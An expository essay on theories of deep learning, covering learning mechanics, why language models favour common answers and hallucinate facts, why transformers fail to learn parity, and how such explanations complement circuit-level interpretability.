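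The linear theory suggests that the order in which a network learns skills depends on how strongly each skill's patterns appear in the training text. To test this, researchers would have to estimate these strengths before training, predict the order, and check whether changing the text changes the order as predicted.

### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that results like these belong to an emerging science they call learning mechanics. It would start from the equations of training and predict measurable quantities such as losses, learning times and the statistics of representations. Their evidence includes solvable models like the linear network, simple empirical laws, behaviour that recurs across systems, and limits in which a network becomes infinitely wide or deep.

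One such limit helps explain when networks learn features at all. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a large factor, the loss fell although the weights hardly moved. With a small factor, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons. Theorists call the first regime lazy and the second rich. The staged learning described in this section occurs in the rich regime when the starting weights are especially small.

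Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. Mechanistic interpretability studies the parts of particular trained networks, while learning mechanics would derive general facts about how training forms such parts. Simon and colleagues expect the two fields to support each other. One reason, which Kunin and colleagues give from the theorists' side, is that interpretability has found many features by experiment but has no theory that predicts when they will emerge.

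Simon and colleagues reject the view that neural networks are too opaque for a theory, because the architecture, training objective and learning rule are all explicit, and researchers can record every weight and gradient. They see complexity as the real obstacle, but argue that a theory of learning could predict averages and leave out most individual weights. Physicists similarly derive the ideal gas law from a limit of infinitely many particles, without following any one of them. Simon and colleagues also argue that a theory would matter in practice, since it could reduce trial and error in training and help regulators describe the systems they regulate.

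These replies make a theory plausible but do not supply one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each solvable non-linear model captures only part of learning and that no framework yet unites them. They also expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. That would be a problem for the division of labour, because the networks whose circuits researchers understand best, such as those for modular addition, are often small and made for a single task.

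## Which language model errors follow from the training objective

The training objective of a large language model suggests some of the errors it will make, even though nobody can yet solve the model's training equations. A model trained to predict text learns which strings are common. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this would affect its accuracy even on tasks with one correct answer, such as decoding a cipher, where the answer's frequency should not matter. A second argument from the objective, about facts that the training text rarely mentions, explains why models make up birthdays. Both arguments belong to Marr's computational level.

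### The pull of likely answers

A language model has to find the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in text generally. In a task with one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second should make no difference. But a trained network estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several answers remain possible, and the second factor helps determine which one the network produces.

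Suppose a model decoding a cipher has two candidate sentences, and the coded message fits the correct one 20 times better. If both sentences are equally common, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the correct one. If the correct sentence is 100 times rarer than its rival, the odds are 5 to 1 against it. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it calculated fit and frequency separately, not that it actually does so.

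This bias towards common strings lowers the training loss, because when the model is uncertain, a common string is more likely to come next in ordinary text than a rare one. The bias causes errors when users ask for unusual answers more often than such answers appear in the training text.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. The likely answers were sentences from a news site. The researchers made less likely answers by replacing some words with improbable words of the same length, and made the least likely ones by then shuffling the result. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences but only 13% of the least likely. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% for likely answers to 53% for unlikely ones. Ku and colleagues report an even larger difference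 in counting letters. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29, a less common number in text.

Rare inputs caused the models less trouble than rare outputs. When GPT-4 encoded sentences, its accuracy was 21% for likely inputs and 11% for less likely ones, a smaller difference than in decoding, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. McCoy and colleagues had predicted this, because the argument from Bayes' rule applies only to outputs. A simpler explanation, that the models had less practice with rare words in code, would make rare inputs about as hard as rare outputs. Practice clearly matters too, since GPT-4 did much worse with shifts other than 13, the usual one on internet forums. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

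### How much of the effect remains

These figures come from GPT-4, which is now an old model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated four of the tasks with o1, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. In all four tasks, o1 also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

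Rare tasks were much less of a problem for o1. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, though it used far more tokens. The accuracy gap returned on harder tasks. For example, o1 was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

This appears to be the latest direct test of the effect, so its size in current models is unknown. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 18 recent models simple tasks, each in four versions, and estimated how often a model would get all four versions right four times in a row. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, the estimate was 98.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it was 97.5% at high reasoning effort but 55.1% at low effort.

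Bayes' rule suggests why reasoning would help. Suppose the correct decoding of a cipher is 100 times rarer than a rival sentence. If working letter by letter makes the message fit the correct sentence 2,000 times better than the rival, rather than 20 times better, the correct sentence becomes 20 times more probable than the rival. The model is still biased towards common strings, but the bias seldom changes the answer, so high scores on easy tasks do not rule it out. Kelly and colleagues did not compare likely with unlikely answers, which is needed to detect the bias.

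A related error still occurs, in which the model answers the familiar version of a question and misses a changed detail, or accepts a false premise. It accounted for 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, and less than 1% of all responses. Misperceived images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the argument about likely strings does not cover those errors.

Earlier studies found the same mistake more often. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that every model tested did worse on trivially easy versions of well-known puzzles than on the originals, and *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes models giving stock solutions to altered puzzles. In *BrainBench* (2026), average accuracy was 40% on questions about errands such as taking a car to a nearby car wash, where the usual advice to walk is wrong because the car has to be there. These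 errors fit the prediction, since a stock answer is a likely continuation of a familiar-looking question, but they would also occur if models had memorised the puzzles. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how common the stock answer is.

This does not mean that likely answers are usually wrong. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) measured the probability of each response given its prompt in open models with up to 8 billion parameters. More probable responses were often more accurate across the questions in a dataset, but probability and accuracy had no consistent relation among responses to the same question. This probability combines both factors in Bayes' rule, so the study does not show how much each contributes.

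### From judging statements to generating them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations. The paper argues that base models, which are trained only to match the distribution of their training text, produce these errors even if that text contains no mistakes.

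Their proof compares generating statements with judging them. Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Now construct a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Use the model as the judge, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges, the share of errors among the statements it generates satisfies

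$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and the total the training distribution gives them.

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half the test. If the model classifies a tenth of all errors as valid, each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates them at least a tenth of the time. If it instead classifies as errors some valid statements that make up a tenth of the training distribution, and it is calibrated, then all the statements it classifies as errors must together receive a tenth of its probability. Each valid statement among them receives at most $1/|E|$, and there are far fewer valid statements than errors, so the valid ones take up only a little of this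 probability and real errors receive the rest.

A calibrated model must therefore make mistakes wherever it cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones. The proof covers any method of fitting a distribution to text, not just predicting one word at a time. It also holds whatever the reason for the model's bad judgment, including the network's architecture.

### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person to a date. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong.

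Kalai and colleagues use a method due to Alan Turing to estimate how often this will happen. Suppose a text contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Einstein, four about Curie, and one each about two other people. Two of the ten statements concern someone who appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. This rate estimates the chance that the next such statement will concern someone new. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many facts the model never saw, though the model may well remember the ones it saw once.

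For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that any training algorithm produces a model which, with at least 99% probability, satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ the number of training statements and $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million statements about birthdays and a calibrated model, the bound is

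$$0.2 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18.$$

The model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model can provably do almost this well, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in this example. With 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 0.9, so the lower bound is uninformative.

### Why the bound applies only to calibrated base models

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. This does not contradict the theorem, because such a model matches its training text very badly and has a large $\delta$.

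Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, keeps $\delta$ small. If we multiply the probabilities of all the statements the model counts as valid by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the loss initially changes at a rate whose size is exactly $\delta$ as the factor moves away from 1. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in one direction or the other lowers the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss is therefore calibrated in this sense, provided that its weights can produce such a change. Consistent with this, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

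Even for a base model, the training objective alone does not explain the errors. A model that matched the true distribution perfectly would have the lowest possible loss and make no errors. The errors also require both a limited amount of training text and facts that the model cannot work out from other facts.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements that do not appear in its training data. Their theorem assumes that at most $K$ statements are true and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are $|U|$ unseen statements, a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$, whether or not it is calibrated.

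The proof takes one unseen statement that the model might produce. At most $K$ of the $|U|$ unseen statements are true, and the data don't make any one of them more likely to be true than another, so the probability that this one is true is at most $K/|U|$. By a similar argument, with 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, there is a 95% chance that at least 98% of the model's new output is false. More training data does not help if the model keeps producing unseen statements at the same rate and true statements remain rare among the unseen ones.

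This extends the bound beyond calibrated models, but the second assumption is very strong. A model that has learned to add can produce correct sums it never saw, because what it learned makes them more likely than incorrect ones. The theorem therefore fits facts such as birthdays much better than arithmetic. Das and Srivastava's experiment is also weak evidence about large models, because it used simple models of short word sequences trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, and the share they rejected closely tracked the share of new texts. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on truth could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. Refusing to answer also avoids the problem, since "I don't know" need not be a new statement.

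### Current models and later training

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in six domains, measures how often models refuse to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model guessed wrong, out of those it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

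All these models presumably began by learning to predict text, so that objective cannot explain why the highest rate is nearly fifteen times the lowest. Most of the difference must come from the companies' data and later training. Argon's rate does not violate the lower bound, because a model that refuses this often no longer matches the distribution of its training text.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how researchers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.4 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. Kalai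 and colleagues propose stating such a penalty in the question.

AA-Omniscience's main score uses this penalty, which changes which models do best. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but scored 46 because it also answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered only about 59% of the questions correctly, but fewer than 5% wrongly.

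Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero in the first results. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives its hallucination rate as 88%. The improvement may have come from developers starting to reward refusals, but this is a guess, because they rarely publish what they reward.

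Later training may also depend on what pretraining provides. To decline questions it would get wrong, a model needs some estimate of whether its answer is correct, and a calibrated base model's probabilities already provide one. The calibration that leads a base model to produce falsehoods could therefore help later training remove them. Testing the base and finished versions of one model on the same questions would show how many errors later training removes and how many correct answers it also removes.

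## Why transformers fail at parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so 10110, with three ones, has parity 1. Some errors of language models come from training text that favours common strings, but transformers fail at parity even when trained only on correct examples. Recurrent networks learn parity easily because they only need to store one bit and flip it at every 1. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, list several studies since 2020 that found transformers hard to train on parity. Solutions for short strings also failed on longer ones.

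The failure of transformers at parity looks like the closest match in the study of neural networks to the problem of the Königsberg bridges. Many people have tried and failed to get transformers to compute parity, and a theorem seems to explain why.

### A theorem about hard attention

Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves the theorem for any transformer with hard attention, in which each head takes information only from the position that matches best. The proof fixes a few input bits so that the first layer's heads attend to them and ignore most other positions. It then fixes a few more bits to do the same to the second layer, and so on. Many bits are still free at the end, but the output depends on only a fixed number of them, however long the string is. Flipping any other free bit changes the parity but not the output, so on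 long strings the transformer does no better than chance.

The argument holds for all weights and all training methods, which makes it an explanation by constraint. But real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average. This makes counting possible, because a head that weights all positions equally returns the fraction of ones.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer soft-attention transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy, but it has to receive each position as a fraction of the string's length, which is unusual. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed this and other unrealistic assumptions, though their transformer has two more layers. In outline, it attends almost entirely to the position whose number equals the count of ones, and reads off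 whether that position is odd or even. For 10110, it would attend to position 3.

Hahn's theorem can't explain the failures in experiments because it doesn't cover the transformers that people train, whereas Euler's argument applied to the actual bridges of Königsberg.

### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin looked for the explanation in the loss. Their central quantity is average sensitivity, the number of bits in a random string that would each change the answer if flipped:

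$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\,\#\{i : f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\},$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For parity every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is $n$. Majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are ones, is much less sensitive. With three bits, 000 and 111 have no sensitive bits and the other six strings have two each, for an average of 1.5. With 101 bits the average is about 8, compared with 101 for parity. Returning the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at any length.

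Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$, so it cannot compute parity on long strings. Deeper transformers can be more sensitive, but only with a tradeoff.

Attention averages over $n$ positions, so flipping one bit typically changes the result by about $1/n$. A later step has to magnify this difference for the answer to change. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can do this by dividing a vector of activations by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.001, every difference becomes 1,000 times larger. But if a small change to the weights raises the standard deviation to 0.01, the factor drops to 100, and the flipped bit may no longer change the answer.

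Hahn and Rofin turned this into a theorem. Let the outputs be $+1$ and $-1$, and let $S_{\rho,n}$ be the average squared change in output when all the weights together move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction. Then

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty} S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{n} - \varepsilon_d,$$

where $\varepsilon_d$ shrinks exponentially as the network's width $d$ grows. For parity the right-hand side is close to 1. That is as large as the change would be if the network started to return 0, halfway between the two answers, for every string. However small the change to the weights, it does this much damage on long enough strings. A transformer that computes parity therefore sits in a sharp, isolated minimum of the loss. For majority, $\mathrm{as}_n/n$ tends to zero, so the theorem predicts no such problem.

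In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, Hahn and Rofin measured sharpness in the runs that converged. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings, the loss dropped suddenly just as sharpness shot up.

The theory also explains why a known remedy, the scratchpad, works. If a transformer writes down the parity so far after each bit, every step depends on only two bits, the last parity and the next input. With this scratchpad, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. The final answer is still the same function of the input, so this is good evidence that the difficulty lies in computing it without intermediate steps.

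Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that the theorem has limits. It applies to very long strings and to transformers without a causal mask, in which positions can also attend to later ones. It describes the shape of the loss and doesn't prove that gradient descent fails to reach a sharp minimum.

### How few weights compute parity

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked how much of the space of possible weights a sensitive function occupies. They proved that a transformer with random weights has, with probability 1, many strings on which no single flip changes its answer, once the strings are long enough. For strings of length $N$, width $D$ and $L$ layers, there are at least

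$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

of them. Parity has none, so the weights that compute it for arbitrarily long strings, with a fixed margin of confidence, have zero volume. This is a real bias of transformers and not just a fact about functions in general. A function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string at random has such a string only about 63% of the time.

A solution can have zero volume and still be easy to find. Gradient descent finds the one best weight of the network $f(x) = wx$, for example, because nearby weights are nearly right, which is not the case for parity on long strings. The result about volume therefore explains little about training without the result about sharpness.

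The theorem also rules out identifying the first bit of a string, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. Yet transformers learned this task reliably on the 100-bit strings on which they failed at parity. Kövér and colleagues reply that the theorem applies only beyond some length, which may exceed the lengths used in practice. For a network with the width and depth of LLaMA-7B (4,096 and 32), the formula gives about $N^{59}$ strings, which is more than the total number of $N$-bit strings until $N$ reaches about 535. The theorem therefore cannot explain why parity is harder to learn than identifying the first bit at ordinary lengths.

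### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do. It classifies 19 tasks as "easy" or "hard" under each theory, proving new results where the literature had none. Besides parity and majority, the tasks include looking up an item by its position, adding binary numbers, tracking nested brackets and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

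They ran three experiments:

1. They trained a four-layer transformer on inputs of one size at a time, from 8 to 256. A task counted as easy if any of five runs at size 256, with any of the training set sizes, scored at least 90% on new examples, on a scale where chance is 0%.
2. They trained transformers on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of network size and method of encoding positions.
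3. They gave the tasks to five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off and inputs up to size 128.

The last three columns show how many predictions matched each experiment. The sensitivity theory covers fewer tasks because it applies only to functions of bits.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Parity | Trained on the task | Longer inputs | Language models |
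|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Hard attention to earlier positions | Hard | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | Hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that compare a sum to a threshold | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier positions | Hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
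| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in rounds | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | A limited flow of information from earlier to later tokens | Easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | The sharpness of the loss | Hard | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

No theory matched every result, and the wrong predictions tend to show what a theory leaves out. Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO all assume hard attention and so predict that majority is hard, but transformers learned it and still computed it on inputs of size 256. C-RASP allows attention to count but not to search for matching content, so it predicts that transformers will fail to find the symbol that followed the last occurrence of the current one. Transformers learned that task too, and 5 of the 27 combinations still worked on inputs of size 256.

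Across all seven theories in the first experiment, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were correct, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks, since 11 of the 19 turned out hard and a theory that called everything hard would have been right 58% of the time. The theories also overlap, so these are not 123 independent tests. But the "hard" predictions were right 85% of the time, well above that 58% baseline. "Easy" predictions are less reliable because they often rest on weights that someone constructed by hand, which training may never find. An "easy" prediction from TC⁰ is weaker still, because it means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

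For the language models, predicting that every task is hard would have been right 15 times out of 17, more often than any of the seven theories. On long inputs, these models failed even at majority and at looking up an item by position, both of which the small transformers had learned. Theories of the architecture alone leave out whatever in the models' training causes these failures. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks, including parity, up to size 128, as expected if intermediate steps remove the sensitivity.

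### Right for the wrong reason

Four of the seven theories correctly predict that transformers fail at parity. Three of them (Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP) predict this because their models of a transformer cannot express parity. Altabaa and colleagues argue that these three reach the correct prediction for the wrong reason.

Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is optimisation, and suspect that the sensitivity theory comes closest to the real mechanism. Their evidence is that the network did poorly even on its training data. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, and the largest training set had 65,536 examples, so the network saw the same strings many times. Its accuracy on training examples was still between 49.7% and 59.1% in the five runs, where guessing gives 50% and memorising the answers would have given far more.

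Low training accuracy alone can't show that the failure lies in training, because a network that can't express a function can't fit it either. Showing this also requires evidence that suitable weights exist, which the constructions provide for soft attention in general. Hahn and Rofin's successful runs show that training can sometimes find such weights for strings of up to 30 bits. Failure at 8 bits was therefore not inevitable, unlike failure to cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once in a single walk. Altabaa and colleagues stopped after 2,048 training steps and used a single learning rate, so a longer or better-tuned run might have succeeded.

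Another experiment tested the diagnosis on a different task, deciding whether a list of connections contained a given one. Small transformers could not learn this when trained only on the final answer, but they could when the training data also marked each connection as a match or not. This suggests that the first failure was one of learning, although the new version also put the question before the list, which makes the task easier for a network that reads from left to right.

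The sensitivity theorem does not strictly explain the failure at 8 bits, since it concerns the limit of long strings. A more general difficulty may contribute. Any guess at the parity that ignores even one bit is right exactly half the time, so partial progress does little to lower a network's loss. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that parity in a tree-shaped model has no bad local minima. A path to lower loss exists from a half-learned state, but it becomes flatter as the number of bits grows. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) cites classical results explaining why parities are hard to learn from approximate correlations between inputs and answers. Those results are not specific to transformers, however, and recurrent networks learn parity fairly easily, so the explanation for the difference must involve how a transformer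 combines its inputs.

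## What these explanations answer that circuit experiments cannot, and the reverse

Patching a transformer that has failed to learn parity would not reveal much, because it has no parity circuit to find. The explanation from sharp minima accounts for the failure without referring to a circuit. Most explanations in the nine cases also work without describing a circuit, but each answers only some of four questions about a network: what it computes, by which steps, why it has this solution, and why other networks share it.

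| Case | Structure or behaviour | Proposed explanation | Main tests | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Sine and cosine features | Algebra of shifts, maximum margin, competition during training | Proofs, measured weights, changes to weight decay | Why this solution, why shared |
| Group composition | One irreducible representation per neuron | Symmetry of the group, training from random weights | Proofs, measured weights | Why this solution, why shared |
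| Months and years | Circles and curves | Co-occurrence that depends on the interval | Curves predicted from word counts, deleted counts | Why this solution, why shared |
| Hidden processes | Belief states in the activations | Needs of optimal prediction, limits of attention | Probes, changed activations | What, steps (one layer), why shared |
| Superposition | Features that share dimensions | Lowest loss when features are rare | Toy networks, overlaps in language models | Why this solution |
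| In-context learning | Predictions from prompt examples | Best prediction for the training tasks, weighed against complexity | Larger inputs, different numbers of tasks | What, steps (one layer), why this solution |
| Order of learning | Strong patterns before weak ones | Equations of training from small weights | Exact solutions, simulations | Why this solution at this stage |
| Language model errors | Pull of common answers, invented facts | Training objective, facts that are rare in the text | Common and rare answers, a proof | What, why shared |
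| Parity | Failure to learn | Sharp minima | Measured sharpness, scratchpads | Why not the correct solution, why shared |

The steps appear in only two rows. In both, the derivation covers networks with a single attention layer, which has few ways to combine its inputs.

### What one finished network leaves out

By comparing their network with damaged copies of itself, Nanda and colleagues showed that it needed ten particular directions to add modulo 113. Explaining why the network uses waves rather than a table of memorised answers requires a different comparison, with a network that kept the table. Wang and colleagues obtained such a network by training without weight decay.

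GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B all represent the months as a circle, and so do word embeddings, which have no layers to patch. A researcher could trace how each language model builds its circle, but these separate accounts would make the shared result look like a coincidence. The seasonal pattern of text explains why the circle appears in all of them.

Circuit experiments also cannot show what would have happened under other training conditions. Once a two-layer linear network has learned a strong pattern and a weak one, the function it computes no longer shows which it learned first. The growth equation gives the order and can also be used to calculate the effect of different data. Raising the weak pattern's strength from 1 to 4 would have brought its halfway point forward from 3.45 to 1.04. Changing the optimiser can matter as much, since sharpness-aware minimisation sometimes makes the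 weaker feature grow faster.

These limits apply to experiments on one set of weights, not to circuit research as a whole. Researchers can look for circuits in many networks or at many points in training, and the results can help explain why training tends to produce one solution rather than another. For example, Wu and colleagues' count of the neurons needed for each representation of $S_5$ helps explain why networks learn some representations more often than others.

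### What the task leaves out

A proof about a task applies to every network that performs it, so it cannot show how one such network differs from another. For example, a network could work out calendar months by rotating a circle of months or by ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues could establish that Llama-3.1-8B uses addition only by intervening on the model.

Their experiments also show where someone would have to edit the model. Its addition depends largely on 28 neurons in layer 18, a location no one could work out from arithmetic alone. Someone who knew only that the model had a circle of months might have tried to edit the circle at the last token, where it doesn't reliably appear until after the addition.

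The task also does not show whether a network uses a structure it contains. Optimal prediction requires information about belief states, but the directions where Shai and colleagues' probe found belief states had virtually no effect on the network's predictions. Emneby and colleagues discovered this only by intervening.

Individual networks also depart from the optimum in their own ways. Wu and colleagues found by inspecting the weights that many of their networks departed from the expected structure, even though the symmetry of $S_5$ was the same for all of them. A theory of training might predict how often such defects occur, but researchers would still have to inspect a given network to find out which defects it has.

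### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

A general reason why separately built systems might agree comes from neuroscience. Networks trained only to classify photographs also predict the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, explain this by what they call the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the fewer the solutions, and so the more likely any two solutions are to resemble each other. For example, a much smaller range of networks can sort photographs into 1,000 categories than can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background.

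Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A therefore cannot have more solutions than B, a principle they accept is a tautology. But the remaining solutions need not be more alike. Suppose ten networks solve an easy task, eight by the same method and the other two each by its own method. Of the 45 pairs, 28 share a method. If a harder task rules out the common method, only the other two networks remain, and they use different methods.

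Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that similarity does follow under further conditions. Their argument is easiest to see for ReLU networks. Take two networks whose activations match at two successive layers, up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). Each ReLU unit produces a kink in the next layer's activations at the point where the unit switches on. An affine map that loses no information cannot remove a kink, so the kinks in the two networks must line up, and with them the individual units. If every solution needs at least $m$ units of a layer to have a real non-linear effect, and the first network has $d$ units there, then

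$$\text{share of matching units} \ge \frac md.$$

A task that needs 60 of a layer's 100 units therefore forces at least 60% of them to match.

A stronger theorem assumes only that the two networks agree at the final layer. If both networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit is redundant, this agreement extends back through every earlier layer, down to individual units. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights. In transformers, individual MLP neurons and attention heads match, but the coordinates of the vectors that pass between blocks need not.

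Whether trained networks meet these conditions is unknown. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are minimal and whether training might steer the weights into the exceptional set. Backup heads suggest that language models contain considerable redundancy. As with parity, the exceptional set's zero volume does not by itself mean that training never reaches it.

The most direct test of the principle is Park's (2026) controlled experiment in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Park trained transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two line segments cross. Park gave the models only code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates. Models trained on one kind of question arranged the cities quite differently from one another, and the arrangement varied substantially even between runs that differed only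 in their random seed. Models trained on two or three kinds were much more alike. In the later layers, their average similarity was about 0.85 out of a maximum of 1, even when they had no kind of question in common.

The models trained on one kind of question also answered accurately (except those trained on crossing segments, which never learned the task), so better performance does not explain the difference. This is good evidence that training on extra tasks can make networks more similar, but all of Park's tasks depend on the same map, which gives the networks a common structure to represent. Yamins and Nayebi show that duplicated units can lower the similarity score even when two networks have the same set of features, so some of the variation between single-task models may be superficial.

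The nine cases only partly support Cao and Yamins's principle. Networks trained on modular addition tend to use waves but at different frequencies, so the task constrains the kind of feature more than the specific features. In the simplified theory of word embeddings, the problem is easy enough to solve with a formula, yet the best vectors are essentially unique up to rotation, so agreement doesn't require a hard task. With in-context learning, memorising remained possible and still had the lower loss as the list of training tasks grew, but it became too hard to learn. The principle can accommodate this if the network's limits count as constraints, and Cao and Yamins do suggest using networks just large enough for the task.

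A task can be hard because few weight settings solve it or because training rarely finds one that does. Parity on long strings is hard in both ways, and because training usually finds no solution, there are none to compare. Park's models could not learn to judge whether segments cross when trained on that task alone, but they succeeded when trained on any other task as well. By Cao and Yamins's definition, the pair of tasks is at least as hard as either task, but it was easier to learn than the crossing task alone.

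### Optimality stories invented afterwards

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many of their colleagues of explaining too much by adaptation. In their view, biologists divided an organism into traits, imagined a use for each one, and imagined another use if that one failed. Their best-known example was St Mark's in Venice. The tapering spaces below its dome are a by-product of setting a dome on arches, but mosaics fill them so well that they seem to exist for the mosaics. The ripples in the curve of years also seem to be a by-product, though it is easy to imagine a use for them in later layers. Word embeddings, which have no later layers, also have ripples.

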